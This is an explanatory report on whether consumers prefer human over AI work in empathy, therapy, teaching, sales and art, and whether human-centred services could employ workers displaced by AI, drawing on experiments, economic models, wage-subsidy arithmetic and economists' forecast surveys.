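The 12 percent counts occupations rather than jobs, and some of those occupations, such as funeral director and professional athlete, employ few people. Respondents also faced no consequences for their answers. Riley warns that people may become less comfortable with automation once it starts. A large price difference could make them more accepting, because someone who objects to AI childcare in a survey might still accept it if a human nursery cost ten times as much.

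### Choosing a person but rating AI higher

People can prefer to receive emotional support from a person even when they rate AI's empathy higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants imagine events such as finding that a parent had died, then choose whether to read a message of sympathy from a person or from AI. In three experiments with 543 participants in total, people chose the human message 57 to 62 percent of the time.

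They nevertheless rated the AI messages higher. AI's lead was 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduates had written the human messages. It shrank to about 0.2 points when the human messages came from trained crisis responders and other writers the researchers had selected for quality. Better writing therefore doesn't explain why people chose the human messages. The preference was also mild, since choosing at random would have given 50 percent.

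In three experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), between 63 and 76 percent of participants chose to discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot rather than a human stranger. They expected the stranger to be more supportive but also more judgmental.

In two of the experiments, Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text chat with a person or with AI, regardless of which they had chosen, and told them which it was. Participants who had wanted AI and got it rated the chat highest. Those who had wanted a person rated AI about the same as a human stranger on most measures. AI's messages scored as equally empathetic in both cases on an automated rating, so the difference was in how people received them. After the chat, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time,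 compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

The two teams probably disagree largely because they compared AI with different types of human. In another study by Shi and colleagues, where "a human" could mean a friend or relative, 82.1 percent of people were willing to discuss personal issues with a human and 25.4 percent with AI. But a preference for talking to a friend over a chatbot doesn't create demand for paid therapists. Comparing AI with a stranger is more relevant to paid work, though people may trust a professional more than a random participant in an experiment.

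Ratings also change when people don't know who wrote an answer. Wenger and colleagues describe a study in which medical professionals compared doctors' and AI's answers to questions from an internet forum, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's answer in 78.6 percent of 585 cases. The doctors were volunteers answering strangers, so their replies were probably shorter than those they would give their own patients.

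People can rate medical advice lower when they believe AI helped write it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which 1,050 people read advice labelled as the work of a person, of AI, or of both. Readers found the advice with the human label more empathetic and more reliable, though no easier to understand. The effect was small. A randomly chosen reader who saw the human label would rate the advice as more empathetic than a randomly chosen reader who saw the AI label about 58 percent of the time. Advice labelled as the joint work of a person and AI was rated no better than advice labelled as AI's alone, which is discouraging for doctors who expect patients to value their checking of AI advice.

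Knowing that a message came from AI matters less to third parties than to its recipient. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that participants preferred AI's replies to those of crisis responders, even when they knew which replies AI had written. These participants were judging messages written to someone else, so they had no relationship with the writer.

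### Trials in therapy, teaching and sales

Trials of real services test whether a preference for people affects results. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a trial with 263 adults in a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Some participants received weekly written feedback from a therapist and others from AI. The researchers told half of each group the true source and misled the other half. Participants had agreed in advance that they might be deceived. A psychologist reviewed every AI message before it was sent and changed none.

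Beforehand, 49 percent of participants said they would prefer human feedback, 13 percent said they would prefer AI, and most of the rest had no preference. Symptoms then fell by similar amounts in both groups. The estimated difference was 1.15 points in the therapists' favour on a 68-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from 3.6 points in AI's favour to 5.9 in the therapists'. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI no worse only if they could rule out a therapist advantage of 3.3 points, and they could not. Telling participants that the feedback came from a therapist or from AI also made no detectable difference, though many did not fully believe what they were told.

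The trial is a weak test of whether AI can replace a therapist, because people who took the course without feedback improved about as much as those who received it. If the therapists' messages added little, AI could match them without doing anything useful. Weekly written comments are also very different from an hour with a therapist in person.

Chatbots that deliver therapy themselves have helped with some conditions. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten trials on depression, in which chatbots reduced symptoms by 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Eight trials on anxiety found no significant improvement. The trials compared chatbots with control groups rather than therapists, so they show that a chatbot can be better than nothing for someone who can't get or afford a therapist.

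Most of the evidence on teaching is about quality rather than preference. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard had 194 physics students learn one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. However, a private human tutor would be harder to outperform than a class of many students, and most pupils need more persuasion to start work than Harvard students do. Parents of young children also pay for supervision, which a tutor on a screen cannot provide.

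Sales gives the clearest measure of behaviour, because customers either buy or don't. In a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals, chatbots sold as well as proficient staff when customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot. Telling customers at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites that result but reports a very different one from websites that tested an AI sales agent called Javo between May and September 2026. Javo told customers it was an AI, and 11.26 percent of the visitors who used it bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20 percent for the websites' own human staff. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8 percent as much as one with human staff.

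Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. The comparison also covers only visitors who joined a chat, so it leaves out anyone who saw that the agent was an AI and closed the window. Even so, a penalty of nearly 80 percent would almost certainly have been noticed. Today's agents are far more capable, and people are used to them, so the 2019 result is a poor guide to how customers behave now. Asking a shop's chatbot about a sofa also takes less trust than renewing a loan.

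Customers seem to want little personal connection in such exchanges. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) describes an experiment in which 386 people read a conversation between a customer and an AI agent. Average satisfaction was 4.91 when the agent made friendly small talk and 5.79 when it didn't. The result doesn't show whether people would have responded better to small talk from a person.

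An agent doesn't have to sound human for customers to like it. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played people the same customer-service line twice, once from an actor and once from a synthetic voice, without revealing which was which. Listeners judged the synthetic voice more human in 19 percent of comparisons but preferred to talk to it in 36 percent. They preferred the best synthetic voice in 49 percent, about as often as the actors. Because both voices said the same words, the experiment tested preferences about how an agent sounds, not about the help it gives.

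The customers who told Gartner they didn't want AI in customer service may have been thinking of older chatbots that couldn't solve their problems. If so, their objection will fade as the service improves.

### What buyers pay for human-made art

Of the reasons to prefer human work, rarity is the most likely to persist as AI improves, and researchers have tested it with art. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas reports an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent and of AI-generated prints by 21 percent. Imas thinks the gap exists because buyers see anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies the seller promises.

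The essay gives no sample size or margin of error, so its exact figures are uncertain. The premium also depends on the print being the only one. Most paid work produces things that many people can have, and few patients value a nurse for exclusivity. Imas extends the argument to nurses, teachers and therapists, arguing that their attention and warmth are part of the service, but an experiment on the rarity of prints does not test that claim about relationships.

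In earlier experiments, Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. But the effect came from exclusion alone and did not depend on the product being handmade. Rich people who want what others can't have could therefore spend their money on beachfront land or limited editions of factory-made watches, which would employ few people.

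In a study by researchers at Columbia Business School, participants rated images labelled as human-made as more skilful and more valuable than identical images labelled as AI-made. The study used 28 images, half by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol and half by AI in similar styles, and the researchers confirmed that people generally could not tell the two kinds apart.

Judgements like these may not change what people will pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read a short story labelled as written by a person or by AI, and asked how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish it. Readers who saw the AI label judged the story to be worse, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much for the ending as those who saw the human label. The label may have affected bids in the print experiment but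 not in this one because readers of a story mostly want to know what happens, while buyers of a print are paying for an object to own.

Music streaming looks like strong evidence that listeners prefer human work. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, mostly to collect royalties. If that rate still held, real listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

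But Deezer labels these AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners rarely come across them. Most new songs by unknown human musicians also attract almost no listeners. A fair test would compare the AI tracks with those songs under the same recommendation rules. Still, the figures show that a large supply of cheap AI work doesn't by itself attract an audience, at least while the seller helps customers avoid it.

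### Pianists, waiters and travel agents

The economist Adam Ozimek looks for evidence of this preference in jobs that survived earlier automation. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, he points out that hotels and bars still hire pianists, though the player piano dates from 1895. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the highest number since 1850.

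The number of musicians has fallen relative to population. The 1900 census counted about 92,000 musicians and music teachers among 76 million people, or 121 per 100,000. Today there are 200,000 among roughly 340 million people, or 59 per 100,000. This comparison overstates the fall somewhat, because the modern figure leaves out most music teachers. A reader commenting on the essay calculated from Ozimek's chart that the number of musicians had grown two and a half times while the population had grown more than four and a half times, which implies a fall of about 45 percent per person.

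Musicians were more likely to keep their work when audiences came partly to watch them. Sound films ended the jobs of musicians who accompanied silent films, because the audience had come for the film. People go to bars with live music partly to watch the band, and they still pay for bands far worse than the recordings on their phones. Live music is therefore good evidence that some people will pay for a human performer even when a better machine substitute is almost free, but also that most of their listening can shift to the machine.

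Waiters are a weaker case, because their job has survived largely on its physical part. Ozimek argues that machines could have done the whole job since 2013, when the restaurant chain Chili's introduced tablets for ordering and paying, yet 1.9 million Americans still wait tables and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1 percent in a decade. But a tablet can't carry plates or clear a table, and robots still cost more than people for nearly all such tasks.

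Ozimek's better evidence is that expensive restaurants are the least likely to use tablets and often have more staff per table, because their customers are paying for attention as well as food. Similarly, Imas reports that Starbucks tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. A company's decision to spend money on staff is more persuasive evidence than a survey, though Starbucks may have been fixing slow service as much as restoring human contact.

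The number of travel agents is evidence against Ozimek's argument. The United States still has 67,500, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 in 2000. Nearly half the jobs disappeared as customers learned to book for themselves on websites, even though these offered no human contact. Most travellers had evidently used an agent because they needed one to make a booking, and stopped when they no longer did.

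### AI companions

Many people look to AI for a relationship, which suggests that humans aren't the only possible providers. Shi and colleagues cite estimates that around a quarter of people use AI for emotional support, and that companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai have tens of millions of monthly users. About 3 percent of conversations with general-purpose chatbots are of this kind. Many of these users may have no one else to talk to at the time, so their use of AI doesn't prove that they prefer it to people.

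Using AI seems to change people's preferences. In a study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to impersonal ones, so familiarity with the chatbot alone does not explain the change.

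These were questionnaire answers, and more than three-quarters of participants still wanted human company at the end. But if a month of short conversations can shift preferences that far, surveys taken before most people have tried AI for personal matters may overstate how many will later insist on a person.

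## Could human-centred services employ and pay enough people?

Customers may keep preferring human tutors and therapists, but that preference will keep people in work only if spending on such services grows enough to pay those who lose other jobs. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that spending will grow enough, and that the forces that once moved Americans off farms will move them into services valued for the person who provides them. Imas teaches at the University of Chicago and is also Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, so he works for a company that sells AI.

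### From cheap goods to human work

AI and robots lower the cost of making goods and providing routine services, and competition brings prices down. Households can then buy the same things for less money, so their real incomes rise. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like good restaurants, private tutors and attentive doctors. This spending creates jobs where customers want a person to provide the service.

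Imas calls these services the relational sector, which includes care, education, hospitality, therapy and many local services. Together they employ nearly 50 million Americans. He claims that human work will remain a large part of rich economies, though he thinks workers' share of national income may well shrink.

His main precedent is farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2 percent do now, although farms produce far more food. People can only eat so much, so as food became cheaper, they spent a smaller share of their income on it. Their spending shifted to manufactured goods and then to services, and workers moved into those industries.

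Farm workers, however, moved to factories and offices that needed people for almost every task. Car buyers didn't care whether a person had tightened the bolts. If machines could do any job, displaced workers' income would depend on customers preferring human workers, and no past shift of this size has relied on that. Philip Trammell, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Patel, makes a similar point in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026).

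Human services also tend to become more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Suppose a factory worker and a teacher both earn $30 an hour, and new machines raise the factory worker's output and pay to $60. The school has to raise its teachers' pay to keep them, so the same lessons cost more and education takes a larger share of spending. Governments see this as a budget problem, but Imas sees it as a solution, because the extra spending goes to workers as pay. The solution is less reliable if the factory stops hiring people altogether, because the school no longer has to compete with it for teachers. Their pay then rises only if demand for lessons does.

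Imas gives more weight to rising incomes than to relative prices. He relies on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2015), which covers 39 countries since the Second World War. A 2019 revision attributes over 75 percent of the movement of jobs its model predicts between agriculture, manufacturing and services to income effects, and the 2020 version over 73 percent. For services relative to manufacturing, however, the model reproduces only 57 percent of the variation in the data. Timo Boppart, using a different model and US data, found that incomes and prices mattered about equally.

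The estimate also covers services in general. In the household data that Comin and colleagues use, services include housing, utilities and television subscriptions, which employ few people who meet customers.

Data on household budgets support Imas's argument more directly. In 2022 the highest-income fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the lowest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Economic growth alone should therefore have raised labour's share of income, but that share has fallen since about 1980. Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper equipment that replaced workers, an effect that AI would also strengthen.

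Rising incomes have helped low-paid workers. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, a 2026 working paper, estimates that rising incomes account for 51 percent of the increase in low-skilled workers' share of hours between 1980 and 2016. It also estimates that rising incomes alone would have raised those workers' relative pay by 2.1 times as much as it actually rose, but other forces offset about half of the gain. It attributes a quarter of the income effect to wider gaps between rich and poor households.

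### When goods become ten times cheaper

Suppose a household spends $70 of every $100 on things AI can produce and $30 on human services. AI makes the first group ten times cheaper, and the price of human services stays the same. The new split depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily the household replaces one with the other when relative prices change:

spending on automatable goods ÷ spending on human services = (70/30) × 0.1^(1−σ)

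| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Share spent on human services |
|---|---|
| Before the price fall | 30% |
| 0.26 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.57 | 54% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 4% |

If the elasticity of substitution between goods and human services is 0.5, the household buys about six times as many goods as before but spends less on them in total, and it spends the rest of its budget on human services. If the elasticity is 2, it buys nearly fourteen times as many goods and gives up most of its human services.

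The household is also richer, which raises the share of its spending that goes to human services if they have an income elasticity above one. Comin and colleagues estimate 1.20 for services in the average US household. At a σ of 2, the household's money buys about 7.3 times as much, so the share would rise by a factor of roughly 7.3^0.2, or 1.5, from 4 to about 6 percent. The income effect therefore can't preserve human services' share of spending if machine substitutes are good enough.

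Comin and colleagues estimate σ at 0.26 for US households and 0.57 for the 39 countries, which favours Imas's view. But these estimates measure how readily people replace services with food or manufactured goods. An AI tutor is a much closer substitute for a human maths tutor than a car is, so the elasticity between human and AI services could be well above one. Imas said in his interview with Patel that economists have no data on this elasticity. He proposes asking customers what they would pay for a fully automated service, and for the same service with one task left to a person.

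### Could people run out of things to want from machines?

Trammell, who is now head of economics at Epoch AI, accepts that even a mild taste for human services could in principle keep workers' share of income high. In his illustration, people get the following benefit from K units of machine products and L units of human services:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and prices follow the value of the last unit. If L stays at 1, workers receive 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. By then, people have almost all the machine products they could want, so one more is worth almost nothing.

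This result assumes that nobody invents anything new. If new products kept the last unit as valuable as it was when K was 1, a tenfold increase in machine output would cut workers' share from 9 to 1 percent. Trammell thinks history looks more like this case, with new products. People invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible, although an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers.

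Human services also take up customers' time. People who spend an evening watching a live band can't spend it on other entertainment, so if machine entertainment became good enough, they might skip the band even if tickets were free. Trammell gives the example of passengers who prefer a driverless taxi and wouldn't switch to a human driver at any price.

Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison. He would still count a doctor's job as relational if it shrank to explaining the diagnosis and supporting the patient, provided patients paid extra for that. His category is therefore much larger than arts, entertainment and recreation, where wages are less than 0.6 percent of US GDP. But most of a doctor's fee today pays for expertise, and nobody knows how much patients would pay for explanation and support alone. The 50 million jobs in these sectors also include some that customers might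 not pay extra to keep.

### Who would have the money to buy?

People need income to buy human services, and automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it. Suppose $1 trillion a year moves from wages to profits. If workers would have spent 95 percent of it, and 30 percent of that on human services, they would have spent $285 billion on those services. If owners spend only 40 percent of the $1 trillion, and the same 30 percent of that on human services, they spend $120 billion. At $50,000 per job, the difference is 3.3 million jobs. Owners would have to put 71 percent of their spending into human services to make up for it.

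Very rich people buy a lot of human services, but not in proportion to their wealth. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg may hire martial arts instructors, yet keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares. Owners' savings finance investment, which has always employed builders and engineers, but it would employ fewer if robots could build data centres.

Taxes on capital income could return the money to ordinary customers. Governments also buy a lot of care and teaching, so cost disease affects their budgets directly. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this and finds that automation raises wages, which makes public services more expensive unless machines save more in those services than the higher pay adds. If voters refused to pay the extra taxes, pupils and patients would get less human attention, however much they valued it.

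### How many jobs, and at what pay?

Care is already growing, mainly because the population is ageing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the United States will add 847,300 jobs for home health and personal care aides between 2025 and 2035, as reported in Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). That is one in seven of the 5.9 million jobs it expects the whole economy to add.

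Demand for staff is less even across the other human services. In July 2026 health care and social assistance had 1.44 million vacancies, up from 1.30 million a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Leisure and hospitality had 783,000, down from 970,000, and private education had 116,000.

These 2.3 million vacancies are few compared with the jobs AI might remove. Cognitive employment falls by about 4 million by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario and by about 21 million in their extreme one. Filling every vacancy would offset more than half of the first loss but only about a ninth of the second. Many vacancies also exist only because someone has just left, so employers would have filled them anyway.

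The jobs that are easiest to enter pay badly. The table gives approximate US figures.

| Occupation | Jobs | Median pay, May 2024 | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.7 million | $34,900 | Short training |
| Waiters | 2.3 million | $34,000 | Training on the job |
| Child-care workers | 1 million | $32,000 | Short training |
| High-school teachers | 1.1 million | $65,000 | Degree and usually a licence |
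| Registered nurses | 3.4 million | $94,000 | Nursing qualification and licence |

An office administrator earning $60,000 could become a care aide within weeks, but would lose about 42 percent of their pay. Moving into teaching or nursing would maintain their income, but would take years of training.

Pay would also change as people moved into these services. If workers receive a constant share of customer spending, average pay changes in proportion to spending per worker. The table starts from Imas's 50 million workers.

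| Growth in spending on these services | Pay if 4 million people join | Pay if 21 million people join |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7% | −30% |
| 20% | +11% | −15% |
| 40% | +30% | −1% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI. With an income elasticity of 1.2, spending on services would grow by about 40 percent at most (1.32^1.2 ≈ 1.40), and human services could then absorb 21 million people at almost today's pay. But much of the extra output in that scenario is investment, and workers as a group earn no more than they would have without AI, so spending on services would grow far less. The number of newcomers is also unclear, because the 50 million include teachers and nurses, whom Korinek and colleagues count as cognitive workers.

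American telephone operators are a small-scale precedent. Automatic exchanges gradually replaced them between 1920 and 1940. Imas told Patel that they found other work, but at lower pay and mostly below their abilities. He considers such slow job loss one of the worst outcomes politically because it never becomes an emergency that forces governments to act. The columnist Ezra Klein, who broadly accepts Imas's argument, similarly argues in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* that helping 8 million displaced workers might be harder than helping 80 million.

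### Would office workers want these jobs?

People differ in their social skills, and office employers have not always hired for them. The economist Tyler Cowen told Fortune (2026) that charisma and looks will matter more and that the "egghead class" will lose status. Imas answers that workers don't have to be Picasso and only have to make customers feel that someone made the product for them. That is less demanding, but it may still be too hard for an accountant who chose the job to avoid dealing with strangers.

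Klein also worries that AI could make social skills more valuable just as they become rarer among young people, who spent about 12 hours a week with friends in 2003 and about five in 2024. But time with friends is only a rough measure of the patience a care worker needs, and people can learn much of that patience at work.

Turnover in care work is high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 765,800 openings a year for aides but growth of only about 85,000 jobs a year, so roughly nine in ten openings would replace people who retire or move to other work. Displaced office workers could find these jobs quickly, but many would presumably leave as soon as something better came up.

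### Countries without rich customers

Imas says that his argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift. Countries that make goods for rich countries or run call centres for foreign companies would lose wages to automation, and their households would have less to spend on one another's services. Most human services cannot replace the lost exports, because a waiter or nurse has to be where the customer is. Tourism and migration are the main exceptions.

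The effect of AI on local jobs depends on how easily it replaces local workers. In the model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, formal-sector firms import AI and combine it with local workers. When the elasticity of substitution between the two is below one, cheaper AI makes each worker more valuable and firms hire more. When it is above one, AI displaces workers, who would then compete for informal jobs such as street selling and domestic work. These jobs are often human services already, and they pay little because the customers are poor.

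Imas told Patel that economists have neglected these countries. He and Trammell suggest that governments or citizens there buy shares in the companies that gain from AI, which would give them some of the income needed to pay for human services. The poorest countries would find this hardest because they have the least savings.

### Wage subsidies

If human services can employ people but not pay them a decent wage, governments can make up part of the difference. Ozimek and his colleague Ben Glasner propose a wage subsidy, which raises low-paid workers' incomes and encourages employers to hire more of them. Ozimek expects AI to make the country rich enough to afford the subsidy and calls spreading the income "a political challenge, not a policy or economic challenge".

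Suppose a family would pay $12 an hour for someone to keep an elderly father company, but nobody will do it for less than $15. If the government adds half the gap between the wage and a target of $20, the worker receives $16, which is enough for someone to take the job. The subsidy costs $8,320 a year for a full-time worker. Subsidizing ten million such jobs would cost $83 billion a year, or about 0.25 percent of GDP, compared with about 12 percent for a basic income of $15,000 per adult.

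Some of the money would go to existing jobs. A care aide on the median wage earns about $16.80 an hour, so the same scheme would pay each aide roughly $3,300 a year, or about $16 billion in total. That would reward badly paid work, but it wouldn't directly create any new jobs. Employers could also keep part of the subsidy by cutting wages, because a worker would lose only 50 cents for each $1 cut. A minimum wage limits how much they could cut.

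As Ozimek acknowledges, a subsidy of this kind can increase demand for human work but can't replace that demand. If an AI companion were so good that the family would pay only $5 an hour for a person, the worker would receive $12.50 with the subsidy, and nobody would take the job.

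## What do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

The cost of a wage subsidy or other help for displaced workers depends on how much work AI takes over and how soon. Some forecasters expect almost no effect on the economy, and others expect AI that could do all office work by the end of 2027. They disagree partly because some are predicting what AI will be able to do, while others are predicting economic growth or employment.

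### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 specialists at AI companies and policy institutes, 38 people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only about one in forty of the experts they contacted joined the sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for this made little difference to the results.

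Participants forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on their overall view of AI and then under three scenarios for its abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and outperforms paralegals, clerks and customer service agents. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists put the probability of the slow scenario at 39 percent, the moderate one at 47 percent and the rapid one at 14 percent.

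The table shows the economists' median forecasts. The starting figures are for 2025, except the one for generative AI use, which is for 2024.

| | Start | 2030, overall view | 2050, overall view | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
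| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 40.0% | 24.2% | 62.0% |

Growth of 2.5 percent is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2 percent, but it is in line with recent growth. The economists mostly cited slow adoption to explain why they did not expect faster growth, along with an ageing population, trade conflicts, and shortages of energy and chips.

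Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in labour force participation under rapid progress to AI. In that scenario, participation falls by 7 points, from 62 percent in February 2026 to 55 percent in 2050. In the slow scenario, where AI displaces few people, it falls by 2.8 points, so they attribute the other 4.2 points to AI. That is about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million. The calculation assumes that the two scenarios differ only in AI progress and its effects.

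The AI specialists expected larger changes under rapid progress, with growth of 5.3 percent a year, a labour share of 40 percent and unemployment of 8 percent by 2050. Their growth forecast is still far below the 15.4 percent a year in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030.

Each participant also ranked ten of 43 broad occupational groups by expected job growth to 2030. Economists were most optimistic about personal services, personal care, health professions and the armed forces, and least optimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. The order was nearly the same under rapid AI progress and was unrelated to Eloundou's exposure scores. On average, only about 16 economists rated each group, so small differences in rank mean little.

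In answer to a separate question, the economists expected rapid progress to shrink industrial and skilled trade work from 13 to 8 percent of the labour force by 2050, while care and service work grew from 46 to 57 percent. They expected office work to stay at about 20 percent. They were imagining capable robots as well as better language models, so the trades would absorb fewer displaced office workers than in Korinek and colleagues' model.

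### Disagreement about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become. To test this, Karger and colleagues split the total variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
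| Disagreement between economists about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in forecasts comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Their disagreements with each other are almost entirely about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

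This result follows largely from how little growth the economists expected even from very capable AI. Their median forecast for 2030 was 3.3 percent under rapid progress and roughly 2.3 percent otherwise. An economist who raised the probability of rapid progress from 10 to 40 percent would therefore add only about 0.3 percentage points to expected growth. If the same economist expected 8 percent growth under rapid progress, that change would add 1.7 points, and disagreement about AI progress would matter much more.

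The scenarios were also broad, so two people could both assume rapid progress but imagine AI with different capabilities. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

The survey is also becoming outdated quickly. In METR's November result, models completed half of 27-hour software tasks, which already exceeds the programming ability in the slow scenario, at least for self-contained tasks. In a related survey in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in this one. But the two surveys' economic forecasts were similar, which fits the finding that economists' views about how fast AI will progress have little influence on their economic forecasts.

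### Higher and lower forecasts

Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, that employers would find 23 percent of those worth automating within ten years, and that AI would cut the cost of each by about 14 percent. The gain in productivity is then

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over ten years, which is under 0.07 points a year. The cost savings come from trials of early chatbots, and the 23 percent comes from the study of visual tasks by Svanberg and colleagues, in which firms had to pay for custom systems. Both inputs look low for 2026. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did a similar calculation in 2024 with different assumptions about adoption and costs, and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year.

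Amodei made one of the highest unemployment forecasts in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei stressed in May 2026 how much more people could do with AI's help, but said in June that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

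Goldman Sachs expects displacement to come later. According to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the bank's November outlook predicts 2.4 percent growth in 2027, no recession, and another year of little hiring and few layoffs before AI has a larger effect. In October, its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers. He found that automation displaces few people when the economy is healthy and many more in downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover after any of them.

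The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts AI capabilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. The forecast covers only what AI will be able to do, so it could be right even if most office workers still had jobs in 2028.

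Korinek and colleagues asked the public about the inputs to their model instead of about growth or unemployment, in an August 2026 Morning Consult poll of 10,980 US adults. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals on six of eight named tasks by 2030, and people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do. The median respondent also expected AI to cut the time for suitable tasks by about a third and to work alone about half the time. They thought a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal search.

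Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through the model. In the median result for 2030, GDP was 8.6 percent higher than without AI, cognitive employment was 4.2 percent lower and unemployment was 4.6 percent. This is close to their "substantial" scenario, partly because they used that scenario's values for everything the survey did not cover. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions. Opinions varied widely, with about 30 percent expecting AI to save no time and 49 percent expecting it to at least halve the time a task takes.

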